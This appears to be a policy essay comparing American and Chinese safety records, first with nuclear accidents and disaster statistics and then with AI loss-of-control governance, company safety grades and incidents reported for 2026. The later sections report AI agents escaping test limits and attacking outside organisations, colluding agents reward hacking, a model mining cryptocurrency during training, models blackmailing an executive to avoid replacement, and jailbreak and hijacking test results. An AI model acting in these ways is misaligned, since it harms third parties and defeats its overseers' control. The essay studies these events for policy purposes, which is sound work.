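The advantages of democracy were largely absent at American nuclear weapons plants. In December 1949 workers at Hanford deliberately released about 8,000 curies of radioactive iodine, several hundred times as much as later escaped from Three Mile Island, because the Air Force wanted to test ways of detecting Soviet plutonium factories. Nobody warned the people who lived downwind. They learned of the experiment in 1986, after reporters and local campaigners pressed the government into releasing thousands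 of pages of documents.

A tank of nuclear waste exploded at Mayak, in the Soviet Union, in September 1957 after its cooling system failed. The authorities moved about 1,000 people from the worst-hit villages within about ten days, and roughly 9,000 more over the next year and a half, generally without telling them why. The exiled biologist Zhores Medvedev described the disaster in a British magazine in 1976. The CIA had known about it for well over a decade without telling the public, so the American government had helped to keep a Soviet secret. Some historians suspect that it wanted to protect its own nuclear industry from scrutiny.

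A fire broke out at Britain's Windscale plutonium works less than two weeks after the Mayak explosion. The government told people about the fire and banned milk from nearby farms, which the Soviet government would probably not have done. But the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suppressed the full report, and its lessons about design and management stayed secret for 30 years.

The Castle Bravo test of March 1954 shows how badly experts can misjudge a new technology. American scientists expected this hydrogen bomb to explode with the force of about 6 million tonnes of TNT, but it reached 15 million. They had wrongly assumed that one form of the lithium inside it would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached inhabited islands, and the military took about two days to evacuate the worst affected. It also covered a Japanese fishing boat, whose radio operator died that September. A Japanese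 newspaper broke the story of the boat two weeks after the explosion. The head of the American atomic agency privately suggested that the crew might be Soviet spies, and the tests continued that spring.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan studied safety failures in American nuclear forces to compare two theories. One holds that organisations can handle dangerous technology almost without error if they put safety first, build in backups and learn from mistakes. The other holds that accidents will eventually happen in systems that are both complicated and tightly connected, because failures combine in ways nobody foresaw. Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted the second theory better, even though American nuclear forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful, which should have made them a good case for the first.

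One of his examples comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On 25 October 1962 a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm, which was linked to alarms at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin the alarm was miswired and sounded the signal for nuclear-armed fighter aircraft to take off. An officer stopped them on the runway by driving towards them and flashing his lights.

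Sagan found that the armed forces often failed to learn from such events, because commanders protected their reputations and inquiries blamed individuals. Outsiders could not correct these failures. In 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government safety engineer later judged that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding, but the public could not read that assessment until 2013.

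Soviet nuclear forces may have had worse accidents, but there is no comparably open record of them. Sagan could write his book because he eventually obtained the documents through American archives and the Freedom of Information Act. So American secrecy was temporary, while Soviet secrecy might not have been if the Soviet Union had survived. But the documents came out too late for people who wanted to know in 1962 whether the weapons were safe.

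### China's safer industries

China's recent record shows that an autocracy can become very good at some kinds of safety. Its airlines had a string of fatal crashes in the early 1990s. The government then slowed the industry's growth, brought in American advisers and adopted international standards. From August 2010 to March 2022, no Chinese passenger airliner had a fatal crash, although China's airlines were among the busiest in the world. Coal mining also became safer. By the official count, accidents killed about 7,000 coal miners in 2002 and fewer than 200 in 2021.

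China has run nuclear power stations since the early 1990s without a known serious accident. Although it was building more reactors than any other country, it stopped approving new ones within a week of the Fukushima accident. It inspected its existing reactors and waited about a year and a half before resuming approvals.

These improvements happened without any move towards democracy. Airlines had foreign partners and customers who could compare them with competitors, they used aircraft that American and European companies had certified, and a crash is almost impossible to hide. This outside pressure created some of the accountability that newspapers and courts provide elsewhere. Miners' deaths are easier to conceal, and mine owners have sometimes concealed them, so the official figure for those deaths is less reliable. But concealment would have to have grown enormously to explain a fall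 that large.

China's government still controls what people learn when something goes wrong. A China Eastern airliner crashed in March 2022, killing all 132 people on board. International rules call for a final report within a year if possible, but in 2025 the regulator was still refusing to release its findings, citing national security and social stability. In 2021 fuel rods leaked at the Taishan nuclear plant. The world heard about it because CNN obtained a letter in which the plant's French partner asked the American government for permission to help. The damage seems to have been minor, and the operator later shut the reactor down for repairs.

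### What the statistics add

Statistical studies can include far more countries than these comparisons, but most of them are about floods, earthquakes or epidemics. *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (Kahn, 2005) used data from 73 countries from 1980 to 2002. Richer countries did not have fewer disasters, but they had fewer deaths from them. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths. *Government Repression and the Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (Costa, 2012) gives a similar summary of earlier research, and also links lower inequality and less corruption to fewer casualties.

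Rich countries are more likely to be democratic and less likely to be corrupt, so it is hard to tell whether wealth, democracy or low corruption saves lives. Some of the benefit might even come from powerful democracies giving more help to governments like their own.

The largest estimate comes from *Democratic Regimes and Epidemic Deaths* (McMann and Tisch, 2021), which found that democracy reduces deaths from epidemics by about 70 percent, other things being equal. The paper attributes this reduction to free elections and limits on the executive.

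Mauro Guillén, a management professor, tracked epidemics in 146 countries since 1995 and concluded, according to Knowledge at Wharton, that state capacity and economic inequality affect the outcome more than whether a country is a democracy or a dictatorship. China and the United States both have capable states and considerable inequality, so if he is right, the comparison between them is less one-sided than McMann and Tisch's estimate suggests.

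There is less research on technological accidents. Tselios and Tompkins assembled data on 224 countries from 1960 to 2016 for *Can we prevent disasters using socioeconomic and political policy tools?* They counted a year as having a technological disaster if an industrial, transport or similar accident killed at least 10 people, affected at least 100, or led the government to declare an emergency or ask for foreign help. They then compared each country with itself in other years so that geography and other fixed features wouldn't distort the result.

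They measured political freedom with a score, available from 1996, that runs from about −2.5 to 2.5 and covers elections, free speech and a free press. When a country's score rose by one point, its odds of having a technological disaster in a given year rose by about half, but this estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. The odds of having either a natural or a technological disaster nearly doubled, which was statistically significant. Read literally, that second result would mean that freedom makes disasters more likely.

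Tselios and Tompkins were surprised by this and suggested that the governance data might be at fault. Another likely explanation is that free countries report more of their disasters. Sverdlovsk shows how this could happen. Its death toll was well above the database's threshold of 10, but anyone who believed the Soviet account would have recorded it as an epidemic, which the database treats as a natural disaster.

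The method is also poorly suited to comparing the United States with China. It relies on changes within a country, and China's political system changed little between 1996 and 2016. It also cannot include any country that had a disaster in every year or in none, and large countries are the most likely to have one every year.

Corruption may be a better guide than regime type to how a country handles dangerous technologies. Yamamura (2013), in *Public sector corruption and the probability of technological disasters*, studied 98 countries and found that corruption makes technological disasters more likely. *Predictors of Societal Accident Proneness Across 92 Countries* (2016) reports that countries with many road deaths also tend to have more deaths at work and less safe airlines. Corruption and education each help predict how a country does on all three. Either type of regime can succeed or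 fail at reducing corruption and educating its engineers.

Wealth also matters. *The Risk Implications of Globalisation* examines 105 industrial disasters that each killed many people, and finds far more deaths per disaster in developing countries than in rich ones. The Bhopal disaster happened in India, a poor democracy. Differences in wealth may similarly explain much of the contrast between American and Chinese safety in the 1970s, and the wealth gap between the two countries has narrowed a great deal since.

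There are many more studies of Covid, but they are just as hard to interpret. Cassan and Van Steenvoort distinguish two explanations for the low death rates that autocracies reported. These governments may have contained the virus better ("efficient autocracy") or hidden deaths ("biasing autocracy"). Knutsen and Kolvani (2022), in *Fighting the Disease or Manipulating the Data?*, consider how both regime type and state capacity affect what leaders can do and have reason to do.

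One way to get around false reporting is to count excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number normally expected. Among 78 countries, the more democratic ones had somewhat fewer excess deaths between January 2020 and September 2021. But the comparison includes only countries that publish reliable death figures, and the most secretive governments may not publish them.

China probably fits both explanations at different times. A participant in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* listed fewer Covid deaths as an arguable benefit of China's harsh lockdowns, which seems right for the first two years. The government abruptly abandoned its restrictions in December 2022 and reported about 60,000 Covid deaths in hospitals over the next five weeks. Independent estimates of that wave's death toll run to more than a million.

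Nuclear power has had too few major accidents to analyse statistically. The two with the highest rating on the international scale for nuclear accidents are Chernobyl, which happened in a dictatorship, and Fukushima, which happened in a rich democracy.

### How much of this applies to AI

The historical record gives some support to the view that dangerous AI behaviour would become known sooner, and to more people, in the United States than in China. It gives much less support to the view that the United States would act sooner. If the record is a good guide, an American lead would be safer mainly when knowing about a problem is enough for the authorities to stop it.

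Even the American advantage in openness might not survive a government takeover of AI development. The American accidents that quickly became public happened at civilian sites, while those at weapons plants stayed secret for decades. A secret project to build superintelligence would be more like the Hanford plutonium plant than the civilian power plant at Three Mile Island. People who want the United States to lead because it is open therefore have a reason to oppose a Manhattan Project for AI, even if it would lengthen the American lead.

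Nearly all the evidence about autocracies and secret weapons comes from the Soviet Union, which was poorer and more isolated than China is today. China's experience with airlines suggests that the country can learn from foreigners when it trades with them and shares their standards. Export controls and a race for military superiority would make such trade and shared standards less likely in AI than in aviation.

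The greatest difficulty is that people learned most of what they know about safety from accidents they survived. Reactor operators got better training because of the Three Mile Island accident, and China got a disease reporting system because of SARS. Democracies are best at this kind of learning because they publish what went wrong and let critics argue about it. But if people lost control of a superintelligence, there might be no one left who could hold an inquiry.

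Learning from near misses would then matter, and democracies have a mixed record of doing so. American reactor companies failed to learn from the near miss at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. Airlines once had the same problem. In 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board, six weeks after a United Airlines crew had almost done the same thing on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots but not other airlines. After the crash, the government created a system, run by NASA, that lets pilots report mistakes confidentially and with some protection from punishment, and it now spreads warnings before anybody dies. Either country could set up something similar for AI, though in China employees would have to trust the Party's promise not to punish them.

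Some dangers produce no near misses to learn from. Before the first atomic test in 1945, American physicists could use only calculation to check Compton's fear that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. They correctly concluded that it would not. Nine years later, scientists in the same weapons programme miscalculated the yield of the Castle Bravo bomb. Both calculations were secret, so no newspaper or independent scientist could have checked either one before the tests.

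## What American and Chinese developers and governments do to prevent loss of control

AI developers, unlike the physicists of 1945, have already had near misses. In 2026, AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, escaped the limits OpenAI and Anthropic had set and broke into other organisations' computers. Two Chinese systems also got past their limits. What each country's companies and government do to prevent such failures is the most direct evidence of how that country would handle a superintelligence, although today's systems are much weaker.

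### How experts grade the companies

The broadest comparison of company practice is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The institute collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June and sorted it into 37 indicators across six domains. Seven experts, including Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, graded the companies from A to F against fixed standards. The institute averaged their grades in each domain, then averaged the domain scores to get an overall score, with an A worth 4 points and a D worth 1.

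| Company | Country | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | D+ | B |
| OpenAI | US | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | US | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D | C- |
| Meta | US | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | D- (0.88) | F | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- (0.87) | F | D- | F | D- |
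| xAI | US | F (0.65) | D- | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.47) | F | F | F | F |

The ninth company, Mistral of France, came last. The American companies averaged 1.8 and the Chinese ones 0.7, a difference of about one full grade. But the American companies range over two full grades, from Anthropic to xAI, which is about twice the gap between the two countries. If xAI held the American lead, the leading company would be one that these experts graded below Z.ai and Alibaba.

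The existential safety domain is the most relevant to loss of control. It covers a company's plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds people, how it monitors its own models during internal use, and the safety research it does or supports. The highest grade in this domain was a D+. The experts found no explicit safety strategy even at the three leading companies, which did better than the rest mainly because of their research and support for outside researchers.

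These grades measure what companies disclose as well as what they do. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. This probably lowers the Chinese companies' grades more. Alibaba, DeepSeek and the American company xAI didn't answer the institute's survey, but Z.ai, which is also Chinese, did. The institute gave its experts a summary of Chinese regulation so they wouldn't mark companies down just for following a different system.

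The institute wants a ban on superintelligence, and one of its indicators is whether a company has endorsed one, but this seems unlikely to favour American companies over Chinese ones.

### What the companies have promised

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer describes the dangerous abilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. All five American companies in the index have published one, but none of the three Chinese companies has.

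The American frameworks place rather loose limits on the companies that wrote them. Anthropic has weakened its promise to pause, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped theirs, in some cases by making their precautions depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's leaders can overrule its Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' consent. Few of the frameworks give numerical thresholds, so outsiders would struggle to prove that a company had crossed a threshold.

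China does have a detailed framework, but a state-backed laboratory wrote it. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that Shanghai AI Laboratory published it with the research group Concordia AI in 2025, along with test results. The framework covers AI that copies itself, deceives people strategically or does AI research without supervision. For each danger, it sets a "yellow line" as a warning and a "red line" that no developer should cross. The laboratory found that no tested model had crossed a red line, though some reasoning models had crossed the yellow lines for self-replication and deception.

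That framework would matter more if the companies with the strongest Chinese models adopted it. They have made promises, but AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek was absent from the second round of an industry pledge and that no Chinese company had fulfilled the commitments it signed at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Compliance was also uneven among companies elsewhere. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that thirteen Chinese companies later signed commitments specifically about agents.

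People who attended China's main AI conference in July 2026 got a similar impression. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese developers generally treat safety as compliance with rules, not as a research priority. The index's experts said that preparing for highly advanced AI this way is "complete passivity." Some people Asia Society spoke to blamed American limits on computing power, which they said leave Chinese companies with less of it for testing. If they are right, export controls that lengthen the American lead also make Chinese developers less careful.

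Chinese developers were changing their practices by the autumn. In October, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported on a new safety department at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and on DeepSeek's work to stop agents from cheating on tasks. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 (the numbers that make up the trained model) because of the model's hacking ability, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

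In August, however, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Chinese developers were making their open models better at hacking while some American companies were slowing down. Z.ai presented one of these models, GLM-5.3, as a help to defenders and claimed that its models had found more than 2,400 security flaws.

Delaying release matters a great deal for an open model because the release can't be undone. OpenAI can withdraw a misbehaving model from its servers, but Z.ai can't recall copies that others have downloaded. That would be a form of lost control even if nobody had stolen the model and it hadn't tried to escape. Several American companies, including Meta and Nvidia, have also released open models, so the countries differ in how common the practice is among their leading developers.

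### What tests of the models measure

Tests of the models show some results of the company practices that the grades describe. In September 2025, CAISI, which is part of the standards agency NIST, compared four American models with three DeepSeek models older than V4 Pro on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models did much worse on safety. But CAISI was testing whether strangers could misuse or hijack the models and whether the models repeated propaganda, none of which is misalignment.

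Two other comparisons come closer. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports on a tracker that the safety company Gray Swan launched late in 2026. The tracker measures reward hacking, in which an AI exploits loopholes to score well without doing its task. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers access to the email of an invented company. Each model discovered that an executive was about to replace it and that he was having an affair. Anthropic counted how often each model tried to blackmail him.

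| Test | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking of agents (NIST) | DeepSeek's most secure model was 12 times as likely as the American models to obey an attacker's hidden instructions | Security |
| Harmful requests with a common jailbreak (NIST) | DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94%, the American models with 8% | Misuse |
| Chinese Communist Party narratives (NIST) | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading ones | Censorship and propaganda |
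| Reward hacking in 25 scenarios (iAfrica) | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%; two Claude models 4.1%; Grok 4.7 50.9%; Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%; Z.ai and Moonshot among the worst | Misalignment |
| Blackmail (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 96%; GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 80%; DeepSeek-R1 79% | Misalignment |

In the blackmail test, the Chinese model behaved no worse than the American ones. Anthropic had designed the situation to leave each model few other options, and all these models are now old, so the test is weak evidence of which country's models are safer today. It does show that in 2025 developers in both countries were training models that would act against the people they worked for.

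By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were clearly ahead in avoiding reward hacking, taking the first seven places in Gray Swan's ranking. Other American developers did much worse, and the open models that did worst included Nvidia's as well as Chinese ones. The gap is therefore more between these two companies and everyone else than between the United States and China. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself, but its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, so the result would be more convincing if someone else repeated it.

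A hijacked agent is a case of lost control in the sense that its owner no longer directs it, but another person does. An AI that resists every attacker could still pursue goals of its own, just as one that answers frankly about the Tiananmen Square massacre could still deceive its developers.

CAISI's later tests of Chinese models mostly measured capability. Its joint test of Kimi K3 with the British AI Security Institute also found that the model's safeguards failed to stop it from attempting cyberattacks. But the two agencies had turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the test doesn't show whose safeguards are better.

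There is also little sign that models in general are getting easier to control. Concordia AI, which runs its own platform for monitoring the risks of leading models, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold, though such indices tend to rise as models become more powerful, even if developers are as careful as before.

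### What the two governments require

Both countries now have rules that mention loss of control, and the most specific ones are generally the least binding.

| Rule | What it requires on loss of control | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| China's registration rules for AI services (2023) | Nothing specific | Yes, for services open to the public |
| China's policy on agents (May 2026) | Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour | It is official policy, but the mandatory standard is still a draft |
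| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (September 2026) | Limited permissions for agents, and human approval of risky actions | No |
| California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | A published safety plan, and reports of serious incidents | Yes, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (January 2027) | Similar plans, and incident reports within 72 hours | Not until it takes effect |
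| White House accord (September 2026) | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No |

#### China

The Chinese government has started to discuss the danger openly. In July 2026 Xi Jinping used the Chinese term for "loss of control" at the country's main AI conference, apparently the first time he had applied it to AI. DigiChina's *Forum* says he probably meant AI systems escaping human control, but doubts that China's leaders worry about alignment as Western researchers understand it. A Chinese policy document may also use "controllable" to mean politically obedient, secure against hackers, or made in China.

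The most detailed official text is the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) from TC260, the Chinese national committee that writes cybersecurity standards. In the preface, TC260 describes AI as beginning to improve itself and asks people to watch whether its development might exceed their foresight and control. "Preventing loss of control" is now part of one of the framework's five principles. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that the framework also covers the risk that advanced AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power.

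According to the South Korean outlet OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, the appendix on agents recommends that each agent have its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and that a person approve high-risk actions. When an organisation retires an agent, it should cancel the agent's credentials and remove any processes still running. The framework also discusses real cases of models that cheated on evaluations or refused to shut down. The precautions are sensible for today's agents, but a superintelligence might persuade the person whose approval it needed.

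Framework 3.0 covers many other topics, including ideological security and cultural diversity, and counts foreign export controls among the inherent safety risks of AI. Its first priority is encouraging innovation. It has no legal force by itself, but TC260's frameworks tend to shape national standards, which officials can then require companies to follow.

China may soon have a binding rule on the safety of agents. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that the country is drafting a mandatory national standard, which Concordia AI's founder, Brian Tse, said would be the first in the world. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the cyberspace regulator, called for particular vigilance about models that escape test environments and attack real systems, as American models had done in the preceding months.

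So far, China has enforced rules about content much more than rules about control. Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must assess its security and register it. The official standard for these assessments lists 31 risks, most of which concern political content, discrimination, business misconduct and violations of people's rights. In the first stage of a 2025 campaign, the regulator took action against more than 3,500 AI products. But the registration rules don't apply to AI that a company uses only internally, and a superintelligence would first exist inside a company.

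Before Framework 3.0 appeared, Asia Society also found that Chinese regulators focused on information security and political content, and it expected proposals based on loss of control to get little support. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a large state-affiliated think tank had given loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. In May a guest on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that Chinese leaders had put the topic up for discussion but "haven't made up their mind". Events since then suggest growing concern, but there is still no known case of Chinese officials stopping a model because it resisted control.

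#### The United States

In the United States, binding requirements come mainly from states. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to plan for catastrophic risks, including AI that evades its developer's control. They must explain how they manage these risks when they use a model internally, including the risk that the model will get around human oversight. They must also report certain incidents to the state within 15 days, and they may not punish employees who warn of catastrophic danger. China has no comparable AI-specific law protecting employees.

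The law has two weaknesses. First, a company has to follow its own published plan, but it can weaken that plan later, as several companies have done with their promises to pause. Second, an escape counts as a reportable loss of control only if somebody is hurt, so a company whose agents attacked another company without injuring anyone might not have to tell the state. The law separately requires a company to report a model that deceives it to subvert controls, if this shows a greater risk of catastrophe.

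The first dispute about California's law concerned loss of control. In February 2026, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards that its own plan required. OpenAI denied breaking the law. The accusation was not an enforcement action, since only California's attorney general can sue for penalties. But the group could not have made it if OpenAI had not been required to publish a plan.

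New York will add similar duties in January 2027, and the Future of Life Institute lists an Illinois law, SB 315, among the American rules already in force or due to take effect. At the federal level, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, a voluntary agreement that no court can enforce. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police" in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

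In June the Commerce Department, which doesn't regulate AI safety, used export-control powers to order Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit early access to GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while officials assessed the model. Both steps were aimed at misuse, mainly hacking, but they show that Washington can quickly halt a valuable American product even without a leak or a public outcry, which some people who favour a Chinese lead would not have expected.

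It is less clear who in Washington would recognise a misaligned model. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists nine American agencies and offices with some role in frontier AI and concludes that none is clearly in charge of testing models or deciding on their release. A June 2026 executive order created a classified process for evaluating models' hacking ability, but participation is voluntary. China also divides responsibility among many ministries and agencies, so despite its central control, it doesn't yet have a single body that can test a frontier model and order a halt.

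### The incidents of 2026

The best-known American failures of the year happened during tests or training, not in products that customers were using:

- From 11 to 13 July, a large group of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).
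- On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, going back to April. Anadolu Agency reported this in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.
- In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed American government websites over the summer, and that on 20 September an agent in training had got around network restrictions to consult an outside chatbot.

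METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face attack. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test would score them. That makes the attack an extreme case of reward hacking, carried out by agents that nobody had told to cooperate.

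People could reasonably conclude from this that practice in the leading country is inadequate. OpenAI is one of the most highly graded companies in the index, yet the victim noticed the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were involved. Anthropic has the highest grade but took more than three months to disclose the first of its break-ins. Despite their published frameworks, neither company kept its agents inside the tests. Both paused some of their work afterwards, but pausing doesn't help if a system has already escaped and can't be stopped.

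Others will point out that we know all this because the companies and the victim could speak freely. Hugging Face published its findings, METR got enough access to count the agents' messages, and reporters could question the companies. Grunewald expected an American lead to have this advantage. The incidents also led OpenAI and Anthropic to promise to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. OpenAI had some in place by November, although the blogger Zvi, in *AI #195*, called them only "somewhat embedded". China has not proposed anything similar.

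The American record of openness has limits, however. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much companies reveal about their models, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. New companies and criteria may explain part of the fall. DeepSeek scored low, but so did Meta, and xAI tied for last with 14. Publishing weights also does not make a company transparent, because anyone can examine an open model's behaviour but not what it did in its developer's data centre during training.

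The two readings are compatible. American companies failed to control their agents, and other people found out because of American openness. Which matters more depends on whether people have time to respond to a failure. Openness was valuable after the Hugging Face attack because the agents did limited harm and OpenAI could still shut them down.

### What the lack of Chinese reports can show

There are fewer reports of Chinese AI escaping control, but in August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got out of a test environment run by the UK AI Security Institute, according to The Standard. The public learned of it from researchers outside China, who could test the model themselves.

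The other case came from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Future of Life Institute describes it only as "agentic behaviors without permission", and one of its experts thought Alibaba had dealt with it properly. It seems to be the incident that Alibaba's researchers described in a technical paper on an agent called ROME. During training, ROME opened a connection to an outside computer and used its developers' processors to mine cryptocurrency. The researchers found out from security alerts, not from monitoring the training itself. Alibaba's decision to publish this is evidence that Chinese companies don't hide everything. The institute's experts also thought Alibaba disclosed its models' misaligned tendencies more openly than other Chinese companies did.

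According to Axios, researchers at the company Dream found that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The agents were apparently doing what their users wanted, so this appears to be a case of misuse rather than loss of control.

The lack of other known Chinese cases is stronger evidence of safety if such cases usually become public. Suppose, for illustration, that an American incident has an 80 percent chance of becoming public and a Chinese one has a 30 percent chance. If three incidents happened in each country, the chance that none became public would be less than 1 percent in the United States and 34 percent in China. A year without reports would therefore be good evidence of safety in the United States but only weak evidence in China, though still worth something.

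Chinese companies may also have had no such attack to report. Their models are several months behind on hacking and they have much less computing power, so they probably run fewer agents that could carry one out. If their models are four to eight months behind, they would match the agents that attacked Hugging Face sometime between November 2026 and March 2027. If Chinese companies then run similar tests for a year or more and nobody reports an escape, they will either have controlled their agents better or have hidden their failures better. Outsiders could try to tell which by giving the same tests to Chinese open models.

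The Chinese government may learn of incidents that are never made public. Since November 2025 Chinese rules have required organisations to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours, far sooner than California's 15 days. The regulator might therefore learn of an AI attack on a Chinese company before an American official learned of a similar one. But the victim would have to notice the attack and dare to report it, and independent researchers might never get to examine what went wrong.

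### Whether the difference matters for superintelligence

American and Chinese companies differ moderately in their current practices. The best American companies test their models more thoroughly, publish more and do more research on control than any Chinese company in the index, but they are also far ahead of xAI, another American company. In existential safety, where a difference would matter most for superintelligence, the experts' grades ranged only from D+ to F.

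Much of the leading companies' work to prevent loss of control consists of looking for misalignment, by testing models and studying their internal workings. As one of the index's experts put it, "detection is not prevention." A company that detected misalignment in a superintelligence would still need a way to correct it, or the will to switch the system off in time. Nobody has shown that either country's methods would work on a system that can recognise a test and plan around it.

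Some current practices would still matter for a superintelligence. It would probably spend its first weeks or months inside the company that built it, so precautions for internal use are more relevant than filters on public chatbots. California already requires plans for internal use, while China's registration rules don't cover it. But American companies don't always act in time. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing of its model finished only after the model had been in broad use inside the company. A misaligned superintelligence might have acted before the testing was done.

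This evidence doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how much the risk of losing control differs between the two countries. In the earlier calculation, with futures worth 1 and 0.6 and an average risk of 50 percent, the countries' risks would have to differ by 25 percentage points to matter as much as the difference in value between the two futures. An American advantage of one grade on a safety index doesn't justify assuming a gap that large, though it could justify a smaller one. Since the grades vary more among American companies than between the two countries, anyone who relies on them should care which American company leads as well as whether the leader is American.

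## Whether to race, keep a lead or agree to stop

Governments have to choose a policy without knowing how much the risk of losing control of AI differs between the United States and China. They can race to be first, try to stay ahead and slow down when AI becomes dangerous, or agree with each other to limit or halt development. Each policy depends on an assumption about misalignment and would be a mistake if that assumption were wrong.

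### Racing to be first

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, trace the case for racing to four assumptions:

- Developers could build AGI soon.
- A country that controls AGI while its rivals do not will have a decisive strategic advantage.
- Every other country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
- Some other country is racing, or probably will.

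None of these four points is about misalignment. To support racing, a person who accepts them all must also believe that developers can keep AI under control while hurrying. The case for racing fails if the danger added by hurrying outweighs the benefit of a better chance of leading.

Supporters of racing can reply that haste reduces safety only a little, because alignment research depends on advanced AI. Researchers may learn little about controlling very capable systems from studying weak ones, and they may need capable AI to do much of the research. Slowing AI development would then slow alignment research too. This argument supports building more capable systems, but not hurrying from one to the next. If researchers need a year to understand a new model and a race produces a replacement every four months, each model will be out of date before they understand it.

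Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that racing increases several dangers. Besides takeover by misaligned AI, they list misuse of aligned AI, preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each do as they are told. Doubting one of these is little reason to doubt the others. To illustrate with made-up numbers, five independent risks of 5 percent each give a 23 percent chance of at least one disaster. If racing doubled each risk, the chance would be 41 percent. Both figures would be lower if the same failures tended to cause several of the disasters.

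They concede that racing might be justified against an opponent that was certain to race. But they think such certainty is implausible, partly because a country's own behaviour affects what its opponent does.

### Keeping a lead and slowing down later

This course assumes that misalignment is dangerous, that developers could correct it with some months of extra work, and that they would recognise when to start. If the work takes decades, or if a dangerous system looks harmless until it is too late, a lead of a year or two won't help.

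In Aschenbrenner's version, the United States also uses its lead to set up an international safety regime. Rendall and colleagues doubt this would work. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first. It would then have to accept American terms, or the United States would have to disarm it without unacceptable losses. Washington would also have to want such a regime, and Rendall and colleagues think the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

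The US administration wants to keep the lead. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His argument supports staying ahead but doesn't include a plan for slowing down. Even a country that intends to use its lead to slow down looks much like one that is racing until the slowdown begins, so its rival may respond as if it were racing.

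### Agreeing to limit or halt development

Proposed agreements include a worldwide moratorium on advanced AI, an international agency to regulate it, and a single international project to build it. All of these proposals assume that the risk is high enough to justify giving up some of AI's benefits, at least for a while. Proposals for a temporary halt also assume that researchers would use the time to make AI safer. The case for a halt would fail if alignment turned out to be easy or if a country could cheat undetected.

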